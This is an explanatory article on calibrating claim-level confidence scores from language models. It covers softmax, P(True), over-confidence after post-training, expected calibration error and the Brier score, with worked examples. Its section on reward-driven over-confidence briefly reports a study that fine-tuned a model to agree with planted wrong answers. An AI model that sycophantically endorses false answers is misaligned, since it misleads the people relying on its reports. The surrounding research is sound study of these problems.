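# Calibrating language-model claim scores, and why averages over dependent claims mislead

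## What is a claim score, and when is it calibrated?

A claim score is a number between 0 and 1 that a language model, or a program built around one, assigns to a single *claim*, a statement that somebody could check and find true or false ("Marie Curie was born in Warsaw"). Most people read the score as the probability that the claim is true. A *response* is one complete answer from a model, and it usually contains many claims. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe typical uses of claim scores: accept the response, reject it, look up evidence for the low-scoring claims, or pass them to a human. To score a whole response, they take the mean of its claim scores, or sometimes the minimum.

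Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did much to establish the practice of evaluating text claim by claim. In *FActScore*, they split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and had people check each fact against Wikipedia. Biographies from three commercial systems averaged 26 to 41 facts, and Wikipedia supported between 42% and 71% of each system's facts. Whole sentences were often too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The systems and percentages are long out of date, but researchers still use atomic facts as a unit of evaluation.

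### Logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each step its last layer computes one real number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. (Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give a good plain account of the whole process.) The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ into probabilities:

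$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to 1.

If only two tokens matter, "True" with a logit of 5.00 and "False" with a logit of 2.06, then $e^{5.00} \approx 148.4$ and $e^{2.06} \approx 7.8$, so "True" gets a probability of $148.4 / 156.2 \approx 0.95$. Logits of 105.00 and 102.06 would give the same probability, because with two options it depends only on the difference between the logits. The difference here is 2.94, which is also $\log(0.95/0.05)$. Statisticians call $\log(p/(1-p))$ the logit of the probability $p$, so with two options the logit of the probability of "True" equals the token logit of "True" minus that of "False".

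Softmax gives the probability of a next token, and its formula has no term for whether a claim is true. Anyone who reads 0.95 as a 95% chance of truth is using it as a *proxy score*, a stand-in for the probability that the claim is true. Measuring how good a stand-in it is requires checking claims.

### How to get a score for a claim

The most direct way to get a claim score is to ask the model whether the claim is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probabilities of the two labels. They called the probability of the first label P(True), which is now the standard name. The same method works for a claim without a question.

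A model can spread its verdict over several tokens, such as "True" and "true". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "true", giving $p_T$, and all those that mean "false", giving $p_F$. The obvious claim score is then $p_T/(p_T+p_F)$, but the paper instead uses the difference $|p_T - p_F|$, or 1 when the two most likely tokens give the same verdict. This is a reasonable measure of how firm the verdict is, but a claim scores close to 1 whether the verdict is firmly "true" or firmly "false". Both scores lie between 0 and 1 and go by names like "certainty" or "confidence", so they are easy to confuse.

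Instead of asking the model about a claim, one can use the probabilities it assigned to the claim's tokens when writing it. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact string, which is a poor score for the claim for two reasons. First, long strings are improbable regardless of content. In an example from Keeling and Street, fifty words at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014. Second, the probability is split among the many wordings of the same fact. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, but different strings.

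The usual repair for length is the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities,

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\Big),$$

which Abbasli and colleagues use for the models whose token probabilities they can see. Fifty words at 0.8 now score 0.8. The repair has a cost, though. Suppose a claim has ten tokens, nine of them predictable filler at 0.99 and one a year of birth at 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.88, although the only token that carries the disputed fact had a probability of 0.30. More filler would push the score higher still. (The geometric mean also does nothing about the many wordings.)

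P(True), the product and the geometric mean all start from softmax output, so each of them yields a *raw score*: the number for a claim before anyone corrects it. Two other methods need only text. One is to sample several answers and count how many agree. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 tries, the score is 0.95. The other is to have the model state a percentage. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared text-only methods on the same 99 trivia questions with two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Percentages that the models stated along with their answers separated right from wrong very well. Agreement with three further samples did worse, partly because the samples repeated the original mistake: all three backed the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine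 errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors the comparison is rough, but the mechanism is plausible enough. Stated percentages had a weakness of their own. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a percentage and kept the answer fixed, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. (One trap for readers of this literature: Meyer and colleagues also report a "P(True)", but theirs is a percentage that the model writes out in a second call, with no token probabilities behind it.)

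The distinction between softmax scores and text-only scores now matters in practice because many commercial models no longer expose their token probabilities. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its logits, but customers of a closed model get only what the provider's interface returns. The setting that returns log probabilities is usually called "logprobs". Google introduced it for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces an error message indicating that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. In another forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt describes getting log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from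 the newer models.

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit access to logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the logprobs settings unless they turn reasoning off, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs among the settings that its OpenAI-style interface ignores. As a result, users of several of the strongest models have only stated percentages and agreement among samples to work with, and much of the evidence about raw scores comes from open-weight or older models.

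### Calibration, over-confidence and discrimination

Write $S$ for the score of a claim and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The scores are *calibrated* when

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that occurs. In words: of the claims scored 0.8, 80% are true, and likewise for every other score. Scores are *over-confident* when they are higher, on average, than the share of claims that are true.

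*Discrimination*, a separate property, is how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, which is why Kadavath and colleagues call it "indifferent to calibration".

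Scores can be calibrated without separating true claims from false ones, and they can separate them perfectly while being badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster knows that 76% of claims of some kind are true and gives every one of them 0.76. The forecaster is calibrated, since 76% of the claims scored 0.76 are true. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores are useless for telling true from false. Now suppose every true claim gets 0.99 and every false one gets 0.98. The ranking is perfect, but the calibration is very poor because everything scored 0.98 is false.

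Something close to the first case occurs in real data. Abbasli and colleagues used labelled examples to fit a correction to the scores of Llama-3.1-8B (a small open-weight model from Meta) on trivia questions. After the correction, the average gap between score and share true was only 0.013, but the AUROC was 0.495. A user could estimate quite accurately from these scores how many answers were wrong, but couldn't tell which ones.

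Scores that rank claims well are enough for choosing the ten claims that most need a human check, even if the scores are all too high or too low. But the scores must be calibrated if we want to read 0.95 as a probability, or to average many scores and read the result as the share of claims that are correct.

Calibration also depends on the population of claims being scored, so scores can be calibrated over a whole collection but too high or too low for parts of it. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts overall, but 80% for the most widely mentioned people and 16% for the most obscure. A constant score of 0.58 would have been about right for the whole collection, but much too low for the most widely mentioned people and much too high for the most obscure.

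Calibration concerns how often claims with a given score are true, so testing it requires only a set of scored claims and someone to check them. The result is the same whether the scores are beliefs, by-products of next-word prediction or something else. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models generally mean it literally, that the existence of such credences is plausible but unproven, and that current techniques might fail to measure them even if they exist. These open questions matter for judging whether a model is honest, but calibration can be tested without answering them.

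### A biography of 20 claims

Suppose a model writes a biography containing 20 claims, each with a raw score of 0.95. Someone has also checked many claims of the same kind, from similar biographies and with the same score, and found that 76% were true. These figures are made up but plausible, since the best of the three systems in the FActScore study reached 71% with the help of a search engine.

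The scores are over-confident by 19 percentage points. A reader who took 0.95 at face value would expect one of the 20 claims to be false, but the expected number, based on the record of similar claims, is nearly five. Because all 20 scores are identical, they can't be used to tell which claims are more likely to be false.

The claims in a biography can also be wrong together even when each passes a check on its own. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and had models write a biography for each name from retrieved passages. The models often merged the namesakes. One biography of "Dick Hanley" combined a swimmer's birth date with the death date of a man from American football. Each fact was true of some Dick Hanley, so someone checking the facts one by one would have passed them all. When Chiang and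 Lee instead required the facts about one apparent person to match one real person, the share of supported facts dropped. For a biography that merged three men called John Hemming, it fell from 100% to 71%.

Mix-ups of this sort make claims *dependent*, meaning that learning whether one is true changes the probability of another, even when both scores are already known. Two claims may both score 0.95 because both are of an easy kind, and that alone does not make them dependent. But if a checker finds that the school in the biography belongs to a different John Hemming, the university degree in the next clause looks doubtful too, even though its score is unchanged. Min and colleagues also found facts that depended on an earlier, unsupported fact in the same biography. They found more errors towards the end of a biography than at the beginning, and suspect this is partly because earlier mistakes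 carry forward.

The figure of 76% doesn't show whether the claims in a biography depend on one another. Suppose the model picks the wrong person in 24% of biographies and gets every claim in those wrong, but gets every claim in the rest right. Each claim is still true 76% of the time, as it would be if errors occurred independently, but the 20 claims in a biography are now either all true or all false.

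Is 0.95 the right score for any one claim in this biography, and if not, how could anyone detect and correct the error? What can a reader conclude from the average of the 20 scores, which is also 0.95?

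## Why are raw softmax scores over-confident?

The claims in the biography scored 0.95, and 76% of claims like them were true. A gap that large can come from the method used to turn softmax output into a claim score, or from the model's training. Training seems to cause more of the overconfidence in current models, but the scoring method could inflate claim scores even if the training were ideal.

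### The softmax predicts tokens, not truth

A high token probability means that the token is predictable at that point in the text, and false statements can be very predictable. Code illustrates this well because tests show whether a program works. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports an extreme case for CodeLlama, an older open-weight model from Meta, on the BigCodeBench programming tasks. Each program's score was the average probability of its tokens, and the mean squared difference between score and outcome (1 if the program worked, 0 if not) was 0.856. Scoring every program 0.5 would have given 0.25. A correction fitted on labelled examples lowered the figure to 0.061, hardly better than giving every program the overall pass rate as its score.

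We can estimate the pass rate and the raw scores from those two figures. If a share $r$ of the programs work and every program gets a score of $r$, the mean squared difference between score and outcome is $r(1-r)$, so 0.061 suggests a pass rate of about 7%. For the error to reach 0.856 at that pass rate, the raw scores must have been around 0.95. They were that high because the tokens were easy to predict, even though more than 90% of the programs failed.

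P(True) is still a next-token probability, even though the token "True" is itself a verdict, and the way it is read off can add another error. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) examines the common practice of keeping only the logits of a few permitted labels and applying softmax to those alone. This discards the probability the model gave to all other tokens, which the title calls the "silent vote", and scales up the labels' shares until they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.38, "False" 0.02 and "Incorrect" 0.15, with the rest spread over unrelated tokens. The score from "True" and "False" alone is $0.38/0.40 = 0.95$. Counting "Incorrect" as a vote for false lowers it to $0.38/0.55 \approx 0.69$.

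To recover the probability on discarded tokens, Badhe and colleagues take the 50 likeliest tokens and assign each one's probability to the labels it resembles, as measured by the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. They tested this on two small models, which sorted Reddit comments into 28 emotions and rated online comments for toxicity. For Qwen-3-1.7B, the expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between the score and the share of answers that are correct) fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on emotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on toxicity. The AUROC also rose, from 0.712 to 0.763 on emotions and from 0.784 to 0.882 on toxicity, so the discarded tokens held information about which label was right.

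These gains probably overstate the effect on claim scores, because emotion labels such as "admiration", "approval" and "pride" overlap heavily, while "true" and "false" have few near-synonyms. Discarding tokens can also make a score too low. If the extra 0.15 in the example had been on "Correct", restoring it would have raised the score from 0.95 to 0.96. Discarding tokens inflates a score only when those tokens favour the losing label or express doubt ("Unclear", "Partly"). Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict accounts for synonyms but still omits the tokens that express doubt.

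### Incompatible claims can all score high

A two-label softmax makes the scores of "True" and "False" sum to 1 for each claim, but it doesn't make the scores of different claims consistent, because each comes from a separate run of the model. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model with little information about a man called Kang Ji-hwan. It might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They hypothesize that a claim's mere appearance in the prompt raises its score, and raises it most when the model has the least relevant information, an effect they call suggestibility.

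To test the idea, they had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 trivia questions, generated alternative answers ("distractors"), and computed P(True) separately for each candidate. Coherent scores for mutually exclusive answers add up to at most 1. The totals were higher, on average, for questions the model got wrong. This was not always the case, since many wrong answers scored close to 0, but a long tail of high totals raised both the mean and the median.

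Their correction, DINCO, begins by dividing the score $f(c_0)$ of a claim by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\big(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_c f(c)\big)}$$

The sum runs over the distractors $c$. A separate model supplies the weights $w_c$, which are small for distractors that repeat one another or do not contradict the claim. The maximum keeps the score unchanged when no distractor looks plausible. If "born in 1980" scores 0.95 and two other years score 0.60 and 0.40, the corrected score is $0.95/1.95 \approx 0.49$. DINCO then averages the corrected score with the agreement among several sampled answers.

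For single claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B, checked with the FActScore method, P(True) had an ECE of 0.433 and DINCO had 0.076. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard, ECE fell from 0.547 to 0.089. Part of that improvement came from sampling, since normalisation alone (dividing by the total) gave 0.164. The method also assumes that the prompt inflates the scores of all the competing claims by about the same factor, which is hard to verify.

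Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same incoherence in multiple-choice questions. They asked six open-weight models for their confidence in each option separately, using MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. When they presented each option as the model's own answer, the four confidences totalled between roughly 198% and 315% on average, depending on the form of the request. Only one option in four is correct, so 25% of these claims are true, but the average score was between about 50% and 79%. A total above 100% for mutually exclusive claims therefore proves over-confidence, even without an answer key.

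### Log loss can reward confidence after accuracy stalls

Classifiers and language models are usually trained to minimize log loss, which for each example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Getting more answers right lowers the loss, but so does raising the probability of answers that are already right. For example, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, making the logits larger is almost the only way left to lower the loss.

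On new examples some answers are wrong, and the large logits come along anyway. Take claims of which 76% are true, like those in the biography. If every claim gets the score $s$, the expected log loss is

$$-0.76 \log s - 0.24 \log(1-s),$$

which is lowest at $s = 0.76$, where it equals 0.551. At 0.95 it is 0.758, and at 0.99 it is 1.113. The share of correct verdicts is the same in all three cases.

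Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that neural networks of the time overfitted the log loss without overfitting the error rate, and that this overfitting even helped accuracy. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti and colleagues (2020) traced the problem in an image classifier to the test images it misclassified. From a certain point in training, the average test loss rose sharply because of those images alone, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

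This explanation became standard, but it fits language-model pretraining poorly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. People who train image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the log loss starts to rise.

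### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A base model has learned only to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues studied the semantic calibration of such models, which is calibration at the level of meaning. They sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped them by meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer), and used the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. This share estimates a softmax quantity, the total probability of all the strings that express that answer.

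Their explanation for why these confidences come out right is that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy reduction in loss untaken. Consider a group of questions on which the model gives its favourite answer a total probability $\pi$, and suppose this answer is right for a share $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every string that expresses the favourite answer by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that all the strings again sum to 1. The average log loss changes by

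$$\log(\pi e^{\tau} + 1 - \pi) - a\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $\pi - a$. If the model is over-confident, $\pi$ exceeds $a$ and a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. An adjustment of this kind can lower the loss unless $\pi = a$. With the biography's numbers, $\pi = 0.95$ and $a = 0.76$, the best adjustment cuts the favourite's strings to a sixth of their probability. Rescaling then gives the favourite exactly 0.76, and the loss falls from 0.758 to 0.551. Training that minimises log loss should find an improvement this large and simple.

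Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, even one that varies with the confidence, can lower its expected loss. Applying this result to real models is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining picks up any improvement that is easy to learn, and argue that this adjustment is easy to learn when the network can predict, before it generates the first token, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. That seems plausible for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

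The experiments support them. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were close to calibrated. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Even those with under a billion were well calibrated, and larger models were no better.

This argument has two limitations for scoring claims. First, it concerns the answers that appear in text, which are sometimes false. Where people commonly write down a misconception, predicting it lowers the loss, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on question sets built from popular errors. Second, good calibration in answering does not automatically carry over to P(True). When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models whether given options were correct, the ECE was 0.021 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.027 for Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.164 for Qwen3 4B and 0.191 for Llama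 3.1 8B.

### Base models against post-trained models

Most people use post-trained models. After pretraining, developers tune these models on example conversations (instruction tuning) and usually apply reinforcement learning or a related method to make responses that earn a high reward or that people prefer more likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how post-training affects raw scores by giving MMLU questions to the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models. They used the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as scores for the four options. They tested each post-trained model with the base model's plain prompt and again with its own chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's.

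| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template | Accuracy, base and chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63%, 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74%, 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68%, 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81%, 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49%, 58% |
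| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73%, 74% |

Calibration got worse in all six models while accuracy improved. The four scores for a question sum to at most 1 and one option is always correct, so the scores cannot be too high on average over all the options. High scores are too high and low scores are too low, so the model is over-confident in whichever option it picks.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports two cases in which instruction tuning raised a model's confidence without improving its knowledge. Tuning left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU practically unchanged (71.8% before, 71.7% after), but the ECE of its answer probabilities rose from 0.044 to 0.213. For Mistral-7B, accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.7% and the ECE from 0.012 to 0.223.

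Factual questions with free-form answers are closer to the claims in a biography. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 such questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models and scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The ECE was 0.018 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.262 for the post-trained version. Accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points lower in the post-trained models than in their base versions, which explains part of such increases in ECE, but far from all.

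Of the answers that scored 0.95 or more, the base models got 96% or 97% right, and the post-trained models between 74% and 89%. Wrong answers with scores that high became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Post-trained Mistral-7B gave 5,499 answers a score of at least 0.95, and 75% of them were right, almost exactly as in the made-up biography.

Post-training also made right answers harder to tell from wrong ones. Disagreement in meaning among sampled answers separated the two with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models but only 0.51 in the post-trained ones. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question with a confident error, 68% of these errors came back as the same false name, so sampling more answers is of little use against such mistakes.

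The chat template's contribution to over-confidence is less clear than either study suggests. In the MMLU experiment, post-training added 0.131 to the average ECE with the plain prompt, and the template added only 0.027 more. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the changed weights are mainly responsible, but their own counts of confident errors conflict with this. Llama 3 8B made 637 confident errors with the template and 108 without it, compared with 18 for its base version, so removing the template eliminated 85% of the increase. It eliminated about two thirds of the increase for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. Perhaps the results differ because a template has more influence on a free-form answer than on the choice of a single letter.

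### Higher scores for the model's own answers

The chat template can also raise the scores a model gives its own claims. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer to the same question in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer was in the assistant's message. The difference was 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". They call this effect "ownership bias".

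The researchers tested all four options this way, including those the model would never have chosen, so an option's position in the conversation was enough to produce the effect. Some wrong options scored close to 0 in the user's message and up to 60% in the assistant's. If the main cause were sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, options would have scored higher in the user's message. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, at 8 points for P(True), 11 for percentages and 22 for verbal ratings.

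The remedy is to show the claim to the model as something the user wrote. With P(True), this lowered the average ECE by 0.098. It is easy and worth doing, although the four confidences still totalled well over 100% when the options came from the user.

### Why reinforcement learning raises confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards pays a model 1 for a response that passes an automatic check, such as a correct final answer in mathematics, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that on some group of questions answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y 40%, and the model cannot tell which case it faces. If it gives X with probability $\pi$, its average reward is

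$$0.6\pi + 0.4(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\pi.$$

This is a straight line, so the best policy is to give X every time. The reward therefore pushes the softmax probability of X towards 1, although X is right only 60% of the time and log loss would have been lowest at $\pi = 0.6$. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same incentive, in which rewarding only right answers encourages guessing under uncertainty.

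Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed the result during training. As Qwen3-8B practised on mathematics problems, its mean confidence, computed from token probabilities, climbed from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from a 2024 competition. Averaged over five sets of test problems, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and this improvement hides the problem in the usual statistic: ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. A variant that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the best policy puts all its probability on one response. That goes slightly too far, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, but a policy does lose reward for any probability it leaves on wrong ones.)

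Changing the reward changes how well calibrated the model is, which is good evidence that the reward is a cause of over-confidence. One alternative reward has the model state a confidence with each answer and penalises the squared difference between that confidence and the result. On the 2024 competition problems, Ma and colleagues found that this reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidences from 0.515 to 0.224, but also lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%.

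Preference training has a related flaw. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\Delta$ is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is always negative, so increasing $\Delta$ lowers the loss however large $\Delta$ already is, much as larger logits did for the image classifiers. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference data. Between the first pass and the tenth, the difference between the two largest logits grew from 3.61 to 4.51, the ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

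But runaway gaps are probably not the main cause in ordinary training, which makes far fewer passes over the data. When Huang and colleagues capped the gap, they prevented up to 35% of confident errors in the long runs but only 2% to 11% after a single pass.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that instruction tuning should harm calibration less than DPO because it uses log loss. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained with DPO was poorly calibrated. This comparison covers only one family of models, and other training recipes may give different results.

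Training with a bad reward does not always visibly harm calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Despite the title, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance. The training was short, and Sahoo treats the starting model as already instruction-tuned, so much of the usual damage may have happened earlier.

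### When raw scores are accurate or too low

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, also breaks the argument for calibration, but it need not lead to over-confidence. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has done the work, so correcting its confidence is no longer an easy way to reduce loss. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models using chain-of-thought on mathematics were *under*-confident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among the 50 samples was nearly always correct, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models were under-confident on the same problems and over-confident on harder ones.

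Scores can also be nearly right because the questions are easy. Ma and colleagues found that, before the extra training, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.075 on MATH-500, where it solved 85% of the problems, and 0.486 on problems from a 2025 competition, where it solved 20%. Much of this difference follows from the accuracy itself, because a model that is right 85% of the time can be over-confident by at most 15 percentage points on average, even if it scores every answer 1. Proskurina and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning raised the ECE by less than 0.05 on grade-school science questions, which all three of their models mostly answered correctly.

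The product of token probabilities is far too low for long texts, but it can be fairly well calibrated on short answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured an ECE of 0.098 for the probability of the answer string and 0.409 for P(True). The model and the questions were the same, so calling a model over-confident means little without specifying which score was used.

There is little public evidence about how well calibrated the strongest current models are. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them give results on dozens of ability and safety tests, but none reports calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include calibration results, and it documented how reinforcement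 learning from human feedback had affected them.

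## How is over-confidence measured?

To find out whether a score of 0.95 is too high, someone has to check a batch of claims and compare the verdicts with the scores. Suppose a model scores 100 claims, giving 20 of them 0.60, 30 of them 0.80 and 50 of them 0.95. A checker finds that 12 claims in the first group, 20 in the second and 38 in the third are true.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

We first sort the claims into *bins*, groups with similar scores. Here each score can have its own bin. We then compute the share of true claims in each bin and compare it with the bin's score.

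| Score | Claims | True | Share true | Score minus share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 20 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 38 | 0.760 | 0.190 |

A *reliability diagram* plots these results, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share true on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, over-confident scores lie below it, and under-confident scores lie above it. In this example, the claims scored 0.60 are on the diagonal, those scored 0.80 are 13 percentage points below it, and those scored 0.95 are 19 percentage points below it. A good diagram also includes a histogram of the scores, because a point based on 50 claims is more reliable than one based on three.

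*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the method to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920. These tables grouped forecasts by their probability and showed how often the predicted event occurred in each group. Plots of such tables followed in the 1970s and 1980s, and machine-learning researchers adopted them in the 2000s.

### Expected calibration error

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal. For $N$ claims in $B$ bins, where bin $b$ has $n_b$ claims, a mean score of $\bar s_b$ and a share true of $\bar y_b$,

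$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar s_b - \bar y_b\big|.$$

For the 100 claims this gives

$$0.20 \times 0.000 + 0.30 \times 0.133 + 0.50 \times 0.190 = 0.135.$$

The mean of all 100 scores is 0.835 and 70 of the claims are true, so the signed difference (mean score minus share true) is 0.135, the same as the ECE. The two figures agree only because no bin is under-confident. If 16 of the 20 claims scored 0.60 had been true, that bin would have been under-confident by 0.20. The ECE would have risen to 0.175, while the signed difference would have fallen to 0.095. Because ECE counts errors in both directions, it doesn't show by itself that scores are too high. Measuring over-confidence also requires the signed difference.

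Researchers disagree about how large an ECE is acceptable. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) takes about 0.01 as typical of a well-calibrated model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which tested stated confidences on mathematical proofs, treats the average errors of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.12 to 0.13) as respectable and anything above 0.2 as high. Our 0.135 is very poor by the first standard but only slightly worse than the errors the second paper treats as respectable.

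### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ of each claim and its outcome $y_i$ (1 for true, 0 for false):

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

A true claim scored 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, but a false one adds 0.9025. The Brier score for the 100 claims is 0.229. Scoring every claim 0.70, the fraction that are true, would have given a better Brier score of 0.210.

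Glenn Brier proposed the measure in 1950 for weather forecasts, and another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, later split it into three parts. (Brier's original version counts both possible outcomes and gives twice the value.) Suppose there are $K$ distinct scores, $n_k$ claims have the score $s_k$, a share $\bar y_k$ of those are true, and $\bar y$ is the share true overall. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

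The calibration term is the squared counterpart of ECE, and a smaller value is better. (Meteorologists call it "reliability", which is confusing because a perfectly reliable forecast has a reliability of 0.) Resolution measures how far the groups differ in their share of true claims, and more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, whatever scores the model gives them. For our 100 claims,

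$$0.0234 - 0.0041 + 0.2100 \approx 0.229.$$

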